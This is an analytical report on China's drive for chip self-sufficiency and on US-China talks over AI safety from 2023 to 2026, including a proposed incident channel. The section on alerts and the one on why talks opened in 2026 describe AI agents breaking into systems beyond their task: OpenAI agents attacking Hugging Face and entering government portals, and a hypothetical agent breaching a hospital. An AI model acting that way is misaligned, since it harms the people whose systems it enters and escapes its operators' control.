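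The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, regards these targets as aspirations meant to guide officials and firms. Outsiders cannot reliably use them to measure the programme's effect.

In the current five-year plan, published in March 2026, Beijing promises "extraordinary measures" on core technologies, including chips. It also makes a "unified national market" a central objective, because provinces have been protecting their own companies and competing to subsidise the same industries. The need for such an objective suggests that the provinces are not yet cooperating well.

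### Rules on buying, selling and travel

Beijing has gone beyond general plans and told companies which chips not to buy. In late 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports*. That September, the Financial Times had reported that China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. Such guidance may also partly explain why companies were reluctant to order the H200, since they were still paying to use Nvidia's chips in foreign data centres.

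A similar rule covers chipmaking machines. Companies seeking approval to build or expand a chip factory must show that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese, according to a December 2025 Reuters report reposted by SoylentNews. The government has not published the rule, and one source said officials prefer a share well above half. VietNamNet reports that the industry ministry also offers subsidies of up to 15 percent to companies that buy Chinese tools. Reuters found that chipmakers were choosing Chinese suppliers even where they could still get American, Japanese or European machines.

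DiPippo and colleagues see a general shift from spending to mandates. Local governments have been short of money since the property slump, and direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchases have levelled off or fallen since about 2022. A mandate costs the government little because the factory bears the cost of using a worse machine.

Beijing also limits what people and companies can take abroad. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026, the commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. It is hard to know how many people or firms these measures have kept in China, because those who drop plans to leave seldom announce it.

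### From Huawei's chips to the machines that make them

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips. TSMC made them until 2020, when the US government used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off. Huawei then turned to SMIC. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes the current Ascend 950 by exposing each wafer several times on DUV machines.

The Hindustan Times reports an industry estimate that only about 40 percent of the chips on such a wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent. If a wafer has room for 60 large chips, 48 work at the usual yield but only 24 at SMIC's, so SMIC has to process two wafers to get as many working chips as another foundry gets from one. Each wafer also spends longer in the lithography machines. The low yield uses up scarce factory capacity as well as money.

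David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its Atlas 950 system links as many as 8,192 Ascend processors into one computer, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

Huawei sells many chips despite these problems. In the first half of 2026, it shipped 572,000 AI processors in China, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. Nvidia had 34 percent of the market, so the total was about two million processors and Huawei's share was roughly 29 percent. SMIC and other manufacturers want to raise their output of relatively advanced chips from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within a year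 or two, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026).

Serving Chinese customers seems to be profitable for SMIC. Its net profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and China accounted for 90.8 percent of its sales, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

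SMIC and the Chinese toolmakers that supply it face a public-good problem. A new etching machine has faults that its maker can find only by running it in a working factory. The factory that tries it first loses wafers and time, while every other Chinese chipmaker benefits from the improved machine. Each chipmaker would therefore rather let a competitor go first and keep buying proven foreign machines in the meantime.

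A former employee of Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, told Reuters that the chipmaker SMIC preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the US restrictions of 2023 left it no alternative. Naura has since installed etching machines for 14-nanometre chips and is testing them on SMIC's more advanced 7-nanometre line. It also supplies more than 60 percent of the furnaces SMIC uses for 28-nanometre chips, according to Chinese reports relayed by the Russian site CNews (2026).

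Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Other estimates for 2025 differ because some measure spending and others count machines. The South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026) reports that Chinese tools made up about 23 percent of chipmakers' spending on tools and 35 percent of the machines they installed. If both figures cover the same machines, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. That is plausible, because lithography systems are among the most expensive tools and nearly all the good ones come from abroad.

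*Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), an analysis from Georgetown University, shows how uneven the progress has been:

| Type of machine | Chinese companies' share of the world market, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Polishing (chemical mechanical planarization) | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% |
| Deposition | 9.8% |
| Lithography | 0.2% |

CNews puts the Chinese share of lithography equipment used in China at 18 percent, while CSIS estimates that domestic production covers only about 1 percent of the country's needs. The higher figure probably also includes older or simpler equipment. In November 2026, Shanghai Micro Electronics (SMEE), the main Chinese lithography company, displayed a model of its next "dry" machine, which prints through air. ASML's immersion machines are a generation ahead of this, so SMIC still depends on the Netherlands for its most important tool.

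### Competition among companies and provinces

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Xiaomi develop their own language models and compete for the same users and engineers. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model priced so low that its larger competitors cut their prices within weeks. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 percent, and Baidu made two of its models free. The low prices helped other Chinese businesses but left developers with less income to spend on chips. Wang reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years.

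The largest companies also compete in chips. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. After the US government restricted remote access in November 2026, Tencent considered moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers. It may spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba favours its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to use more chips of its own design. Tencent and ByteDance will still buy from Huawei.

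If these companies all backed one chip design, its software would probably improve faster, and SMIC could concentrate on a single product. But each has reasons not to. A dominant chip supplier could charge them more, and Huawei competes with Alibaba and Tencent in cloud computing. They are also moving their budgets reluctantly. "It sets everyone back in China," Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the US rule. Z.ai is behind schedule on its next main model, and Moonshot has warned that its major releases could take more than a year instead of six months.

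Chinese toolmakers have also been undercutting one another. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* reports that sales by the toolmaker AMEC rose 36.6 percent in 2025, but its gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs) fell by 1.9 percentage points to 39.2 percent. Naura's margin also fell. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, blames competition among Chinese suppliers for the business of factories that foreign companies used to serve. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that revenue grew at nine of ten listed toolmakers in the first half of 2026, but gross margins mostly did not.

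Provincial governments duplicate one another's projects so often that Xi complained about it in July 2025. He listed AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?" DiPippo and colleagues explain that local officials still win promotion mainly through economic growth, so each has a reason to build a data centre or fund a chip company even if the next province has done the same.

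The rewards of local investment can be very large. The city of Hefei put 10 million yuan into the memory maker CXMT in 2016, when the company had no products or customers, and CXMT raised $8.6 billion when it listed its shares in 2026. City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* describes Hefei's investment and reports that Shenzhen and Wuhan have since announced their own industrial funds. Hefei officials may well have seen their city, rather than China as a whole, as the in-group that mattered.

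Yang and Zhang (2026) argue that the central government encourages much of this rivalry. They compare the government to a platform company that sets up markets so that firms compete hard and the country becomes more capable. If they are right, China can gain on the United States even if its companies cooperate little, and its progress in chips is weak evidence of whether they do.

Some companies do pool their money. In June 2026 affiliates of CXMT, Alibaba and AMEC joined a 3.91 billion yuan fund for long-term chip research (Avcioglu, 2026, *Chinese chip firms launch $577M fund to boost tech race*). These affiliates contributed about 48 percent of the money, and a Shanghai state fund another 20 percent. This is the closest Chinese example to a public-goods game, in which players contribute to a common pool and share the return even with those who gave nothing. But the fund's contributors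 own shares in it and will keep any profits.

### Are open models a public good?

Many Chinese developers release the weights of their models, so anyone can download, modify and run them without helping to pay for the training. The weights are therefore a public good, and Chinese companies have used one another's. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released smaller models made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen on R1's output.

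DeepSeek did the same with versions of Llama, a model from Meta. An American start-up can also download DeepSeek's weights on the same terms as a Chinese one. Open release is therefore a public good that both sides can use, rather than parochial cooperation. It is closer to the option in Weisel and Böhm's experiment that helped both groups, which most football fans refused to choose when it would help their club's historic rival.

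The developers probably aren't being generous to the United States either. Free weights attract users and engineers, and they put pressure on the prices American companies can charge. They also let other people run a model on their own hardware, which is useful to a developer short of chips. Most developers keep their training data and much of their engineering knowledge to themselves. A company that shared those only with its Chinese competitors would be a much better example of parochial cooperation.

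### Before and after the controls of 2022

Some of China's policies are much older than the US controls of October 2022, so those controls cannot have caused them:

| | Before October 2022 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Semiconductor "megaproject" (2006), Made in China 2025 (2015), AI as a strategic technology (2017) | AI Plus (2025), current five-year plan (2026) |
| State investment | Big Fund, first and second phases (2014, 2019) | Big Fund, third phase (2024), AI fund (2025) |
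| Organisation | Official calls for a "new whole-nation system" (by 2020) | Central Science and Technology Commission (2023) |
| Purchasing | Lists favouring Chinese technology, withdrawn after foreign objections | Ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, half-Chinese rule for factory equipment (2025) |

Made in China 2025 was a plan to raise Chinese manufacturing to the level of the leading industrial powers. It came seven years before the controls and may have helped bring them about, since US officials cited it as a threat when the trade war began in 2018. DiPippo and colleagues trace China's wish to match foreign industrial power back to its last imperial dynasty.

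However, the rivalry is older than the controls. In 2018 the US government banned sales of American components to ZTE, then restricted Huawei. The second phase of the Big Fund and the calls for a whole-nation system came after these actions and may have been a response.

Later policies may also have other causes. The government announced its AI fund days after Washington tightened its chip rules in January 2025, but a fund of that size must have taken longer to prepare. Wang links the third phase of the Big Fund to the launch of ChatGPT, which prompted investment in many countries.

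Changes in behaviour are more informative than changes in policy. In 2022, after eight years of Big Fund support and official self-sufficiency targets, and despite the worsening rivalry, SMIC still preferred American machines, according to the Naura employee. It began working seriously with Chinese toolmakers when it could no longer buy the machines it wanted. The strictest purchasing rules came later.

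### Why orders and subsidies are weak evidence

A player in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma who keeps the money risks only a teammate's disapproval, so a contribution is voluntary. A Chinese chipmaker that buys foreign machines may be denied permission to build its factory, so its decision to buy domestic ones may not be voluntary.

A chipmaker will buy Chinese tools if *g* × *v* + *s* > *c*, where *v* is the country's gain from better Chinese tools, *g* is the weight the chipmaker puts on that gain, *s* is the penalty for buying foreign tools and *c* is the extra cost of buying Chinese ones. Suppose a foreign machine costs 100 million yuan. A Chinese one costs 70 million but will spoil 40 million yuan's worth of chips before it works properly, so *c* is 10 million. If there is no penalty, a chipmaker that cares only about its own profits will buy the foreign machine.

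A 15 percent subsidy on the Chinese machine is worth 10.5 million yuan, which makes it slightly cheaper overall. The half-Chinese rule raises *s*, because a company that ignores it may lose the whole factory. A US export control can have the same effect by taking the foreign machine off the market. In each case the same profit-seeking chipmaker now buys the Chinese machine, even though its *g* has not changed. The subsidy, the rule and the export controls have all been in force together since 2025, so we cannot conclude from the rise in Chinese toolmakers' sales that a common rival has made chipmakers more public-spirited.

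The rule suggests, if anything, that voluntary purchases were falling short of what Beijing wanted. Enforcement is imperfect, so some chipmakers may have done more than they had to out of patriotism. But officials have let companies know that they prefer more than half, and companies that exceed the minimum may simply want to please them.

Commercial demand is not good evidence of cooperation either, because companies may buy Chinese chips purely out of self-interest. The chip designer Hygon attributes part of its growth to a shift from policy-driven to market-driven demand for Chinese chips, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months*. If that is right, its customers are buying because the chips suit them. Others may be buying to protect themselves against future US restrictions.

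The competition inside China is also weaker evidence against parochial cooperation than it first appears. Teammates in the experiments had no customers to win from one another, while Alibaba and Tencent were commercial rivals long before the US controls and would probably compete under any government. A better test would be whether a company free to buy Nvidia's chips would choose worse Chinese ones without a government order or subsidy. Tencent could still rent Nvidia's chips abroad and was planning to spend 30 billion yuan on them.

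## Talks on AI safety between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China can force the other to discuss AI safety, so when they agree on something, both presumably expect to gain from it. In the chip trade, cooperation within each bloc depends heavily on penalties. Beijing can order a Chinese chipmaker to buy Chinese tools, and Washington can threaten a Dutch toolmaker. The safety talks are therefore a fairer test of cooperation between rivals than the chip trade is of cooperation within a bloc.

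Leaders can announce more at a summit than their officials ever carry out, so it helps to rate each contact by the furthest stage it reached:

1. Meeting held: leaders or officials discussed AI risk but published no shared commitment.
2. Text agreed: both governments published the same commitment, jointly or in matching statements.
3. Procedure working: officials have tested or used what the text set up.
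4. Conduct changed: a government, army or company behaves differently as a result.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and invited China despite objections from some British politicians. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. On the second day, the United States, Britain and other like-minded governments reached a narrower understanding with leading AI companies on testing new models, but China had no part in it.

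Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI risk. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to a Chinese radio report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the delegations discussed AI's risks and how the world should govern it, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date to meet again.

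Officials discussed a second round later that year, but it never took place, and neither government fully explained why. Export controls were probably part of the reason. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi used much of his opening statement to criticise the controls, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). China had also suspended talks on nuclear arms control that July over a separate dispute, US weapons sales to Taiwan.

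In Lima, the two governments made their first shared commitment on how AI may be used, having agreed only to talk a year earlier. Two months before Biden left office, he and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Beijing had resisted talks on nuclear arms for years and had never said this before. But the promise was easy to make, since neither government was known to want AI to make that decision, and neither could check whether the other was keeping its word.

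### No talks in 2025

Washington and Beijing held no official talks on AI safety in 2025. They had never set a date for a second round after the Geneva talks, so neither announced a cancellation. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In February his vice president, JD Vance, warned a summit in Paris against regulating AI too heavily. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

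For much of the year the two governments fought over tariffs and China's exports of rare-earth minerals. Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China's account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects on which the countries could cooperate, but neither side published a commitment on AI safety.

That year best fits the prediction that rivalry stalls cooperation between the blocs. But the new administration's limited interest in AI safety at home is a simpler explanation that also fits. The administration might not have sought talks with Beijing even if the two countries had been on good terms.

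### The summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the leaders agreed to set up joint boards on trade and investment. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) jointly credits the May and September summits with improving communication about AI risks. The published commitments on AI date from September.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held preparatory talks in New York on 20 September. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line" for reporting AI accidents. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he also wanted both sides to agree on which dangers mattered most, and that he gave uncontrollable agents and hackers outside government as examples. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this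 the two countries' first AI dialogue, which is true only if one excludes their earlier talks in Geneva.

Trump seemed less keen. On 24 September, before his meeting with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and claimed that China did too. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that Xi, speaking on the White House grounds, then put AI first among the subjects the two countries should discuss.

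The White House nevertheless announced the dialogue and the incident channel the following day, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council confirmed them a day later in almost the same words. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

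Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

| Date | Contact | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Text agreed, with many other countries |
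| November 2023 | Biden and Xi near San Francisco | Text agreed, to hold talks |
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | Meeting held |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Text agreed, on nuclear weapons |
| 2025 | No official talks on AI safety | None |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Meeting held |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He in New York | Meeting held |
| 24–26 September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Text agreed, on a dialogue and an incident channel |
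| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Meeting held |

The two governments have agreed on four texts in three years, and none is known to have led to a working procedure. The agreement to hold talks came closest, since it led to one round of them. The September text still goes further than the others, because it commits the two governments to build something, and outsiders could later check whether they had.

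### What the two governments have agreed to build

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* compares the American and Chinese announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. Before his speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent had said little in public about the dialogue's contents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he now expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

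| | White House and Treasury | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits; Bessent adds testing methods and human control | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed; Bessent adds that it is for serious incidents | Agreed |
| Who runs the channel, what triggers an alert, what an alert must contain | Not published | Not published |

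The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese government used "AI" in its own text. The difference matters little as long as both mean the same technology, though it would matter more if Beijing later argued that an agreement on super intelligence did not cover an incident involving an ordinary chatbot.

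It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. The Korea Times assumed in September that the exchange would be the Shenzhen summit itself. If it was, the governments met their deadline with a short conversation that also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that neither government had announced a separate date. By early December, neither appeared to have announced a working session of AI officials. The officials may have met without announcing it, as diplomats often do.

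The channel does not seem to be running either. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no start date in September. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in Brazil's Veja, reported on the day of the Shenzhen summit that the governments still had to settle the details and should do so within days. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, mentions neither the channel nor the dialogue.

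### How an alert would work

If an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers in Shanghai while trying to complete an unrelated task, the company would have to notice before any channel between governments could carry a warning. That can take days. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, between July 11 and 13, 2026, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

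The company then has to tell the US government. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told the US-funded broadcaster VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks one likely trigger would be an agent getting into websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would set a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts a hospital.

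With a low threshold, officials would send an alert about the break-in before anyone was hurt, but they might have to send so many alerts that nobody read them carefully. A high threshold would keep alerts rare, but some would arrive after the hospital had closed.

Next, someone in Washington has to contact someone in Beijing, and the governments have not said who either person would be. Triolo thinks the job would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says both leaders should hear quickly if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons.

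The American official also has to decide what to disclose. The hospital's engineers need to know how the agent got in, but telling them could reveal what the model can do, or a weakness in software that American hospitals also use. Triolo says whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect such information.

Finally, the Chinese official has to believe the message. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the countries have no shared criteria for an alert and no common understanding of how to respond to one. Either could therefore mistake an accident for an attack. A warning that arrived before the hospital had discovered the break-in would be much more convincing than one that arrived after Beijing had complained.

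A channel for exchanging warnings can benefit both governments, unlike the free gift that football fans refused to give their rivals. Each country receives warnings, and sending one makes it less likely to suffer retaliation for something it did not intend. By Jervis's reasoning, neither side risks much by taking part.

Sisson divides possible incidents into research accidents and deliberate attacks using AI. Governments have less incentive to report the attacks. A government whose hackers were behind one would not report it, and could use the channel to pass it off as an accident.

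### Human control of military decisions

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen summit to keep humans involved in military decisions. He described the understanding to CNBC on 20 November in two ways that differ in scope. He said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and also that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as AsiaOne quotes him. A drone that chooses and attacks a single truck would break the broader version of the rule but might be allowed under the narrower one.

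In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not mention military decisions or any agreement between the leaders on AI. Xi's statement is broader than Bessent's because it is not limited to war, but it describes what the two countries should do, while Bessent described something both had accepted.

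VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work in practice. Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a more specific agreement, or the leaders may have privately agreed to something Beijing preferred not to publish. On the scale used here, the understanding counts only as a meeting held. The Lima promise of 2024 covered much less, but both governments published it.

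If both armies kept to the broad version, they would make decisions more slowly, because a person would have to approve each one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make its decisions faster than an opponent can. Each army would also have to trust that the other was accepting the same delay, because a government cannot easily tell from outside whether a person or a program gave the order to fire. The understanding is therefore much harder to keep than an agreement on accident warnings, and Beijing's silence about it is not very surprising.

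### Global rules and China's proposed organisation

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology almost entirely good but said it had some bad elements that needed watching. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

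Trump's two positions differ partly in who would write the rules. He objected to rules that many countries would write together, and a day later he promised guardrails that he and Xi would write alone. The positions are compatible, especially for the president of a country that would have much more say negotiating with one rival than with 190 states. Xi asked for more communication and coordination, which would not require China to accept a binding limit.

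China's plans for wider cooperation are more formal. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and the Chinese government offered the city as its headquarters. The organisation would help countries, especially developing ones, coordinate their AI rules and share the technology. Xi promoted the idea again at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November. The Trump administration had already rejected centralised international control of AI at the United Nations in September.

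This plan could help the two blocs cooperate, since it left room for the United States to join. It could also help China build a larger bloc by giving governments outside the US-led group a reason to adopt Chinese models and standards. Roytburg links the September AI talks to Beijing's efforts to win over other countries with free models. Washington was almost certain to reject the plan, so the offer is weak evidence that Beijing expected the two countries to cooperate.

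### Experts and scientists

Private experts held talks while officials were not meeting. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The Financial Times later reported that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and another Western company met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023, without publicity. A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together well-known Western and Chinese computer scientists since 2023. Participants at its March 2024 meeting in Beijing agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

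These texts are more specific than anything the two governments have signed, largely because they bind nobody. A professor can endorse a red line without having to persuade an army or a company to respect it. But the meetings continue when official talks stop. Asia Financial reports that American scholars and retired officials kept discussing nuclear weapons with Chinese academics after the official talks stalled. The experts may also have made it easier for officials to resume talks in 2026 by working out beforehand what each side means by terms such as "human control", though it is hard to say how much officials used their work.

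Joint research papers are one measure of cooperation that governments don't arrange. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. No other two countries produced as many together. But the number grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the smallest annual rise since 2010.

A more recent count covers papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The magazine Wired found that 141 of 5,290 papers (2.7 percent) in 2025 had authors from institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 percent) in 2024. Joint papers grew more slowly than the total, but we would expect a much sharper drop after three years of export controls if rivalry had stopped scientists from working together.

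The figures are limited evidence about the rivalry. They come from one conference, and a paper accepted in 2025 may come from a partnership that began years earlier. The share can also fall just because Chinese laboratories publish more on their own as they grow. Most importantly, the papers cover all of AI, and many probably have nothing to do with safety.

### The hotline and the incidents agreement

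American and Soviet leaders reached safety agreements while each country had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to send, decode and translate. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link.

The memorandum was short, but a technical annex specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end. The line carried typed messages because the negotiators thought speech was easier to misunderstand. It opened on 30 August, ten weeks after the signing.

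The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake, the United States sent aircraft towards the ship from a carrier in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken them for part of an attack on Egypt, a Soviet partner. An AI incident channel should do roughly the same thing, by explaining an alarming event before the other side reacts to it.

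Through the 1960s, American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft followed each other closely, pretended to attack and sometimes collided. The US government proposed talks in 1968, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972. Each navy promised, among other things, not to aim its guns or missiles at the other's ships, and to warn of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies also met every year to go over what had gone wrong. Collisions and mock attacks became less common, though they did not stop.

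| | Stage reached | Time from agreement to use |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Procedure working | Ten weeks |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Conduct changed | In force on signing |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | Text agreed | Not known to be working after ten weeks |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI channel. In 1963 everyone knew that the superpowers' leaders would send the messages, and the engineers only had to connect two buildings. A collision at sea is also obvious to both crews, whereas a company may need days to learn that its own software has broken into another system. Still, the two governments could quickly name an office and exchange telephone numbers, and settle the threshold later.

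American officials have also found that a channel to Beijing may not help if Chinese officials don't answer. After the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Moscow and Washington tested their hotline around the clock for decades, partly so each side would know someone was at the other end.

Both Cold War agreements reduced a danger that threatened the two countries equally without limiting what weapons either could build, which may be why the rivals could agree to them. The American and Soviet navies also kept meeting when relations worsened again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The Chinese government has more often suspended talks in protest.

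### Why the talks opened in 2026

The rivalry was at least as intense in 2026 as in 2025, so it alone cannot explain why the talks resumed. There are three main possible explanations.

One is fear. The attack on Hugging Face involved nearly 700 agents, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. According to Veja, agents also entered several US government websites, and other laboratories then reported similar cases. Bessent brought up Hugging Face in the interview where he announced the incident line. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's words at the White House reflected growing concern in China that neither government could contain the technology.

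Fear explains well why the agreement was about a channel for AI incidents, since it came after a summer of them. It explains the slow progress since then less well, because frightened governments would probably have wanted a working telephone line by November. Bessent and some Chinese officials may have been worried, and Trump much less so. Lawmakers and industry leaders had been urging him to seek a safety agreement, and by November he was also under pressure over a series of technology outages at home, according to WGCU.

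The trade truce is another possible explanation. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiate on both trade and AI, so a tariff dispute could have taken up all their time. In September the governments moved the truce's expiry from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, but by then it had lasted more than ten months without an AI agreement. The truce probably made talks possible but gave neither government a reason to hold them.

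The talks also survived a serious provocation three days before the Shenzhen summit, when the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, yet Xi still met Trump and asked for closer coordination on AI. In 2024, the Chinese government had broken off nuclear talks over a dispute about Taiwan. Either it now values talks on AI more than it valued the nuclear talks, or it did not want to spoil a summit it was hosting.

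The third candidate is the leaders' personal relationship. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and planned to meet again in December. Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which Ng says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him, "As long as you and I are in charge ..."

Frequent summits give officials deadlines and something to announce. But Trump's friendship with Xi does not explain why officials announced something about AI, since Trump went into the September summit saying he wanted no new limits on it. Bessent seems to have pushed for the channel during the preparations. Biden and Xi were less friendly, but they also agreed on human control of nuclear weapons.

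The incidents probably explain what the governments agreed on, and the truce and the summits explain why they could agree in September. All three were present at once, so it is not yet clear whether one alone would have been enough. The truce expires in January. If it lapses and officials still build the channel, shared fear will look like the stronger cause. If tariffs return and the dialogue stops, as it did after Geneva, the agreement will look more like a by-product of better trade relations.

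### How much more is possible

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September agreement may already be close to the limit of what the two countries can agree to. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China therefore has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the US lead, and the United States fears that any pause would let China catch up. McGuire, who also supports tighter chip controls through the MATCH Act, still thinks talks could build some confidence.

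Before the September summit, Aalok Mehta of CSIS correctly predicted that it would produce a hotline. He told the Los Angeles Times that the hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. He also expected the two sides to discuss obstacles to cooperation such as distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models this way. Chan suggests starting by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

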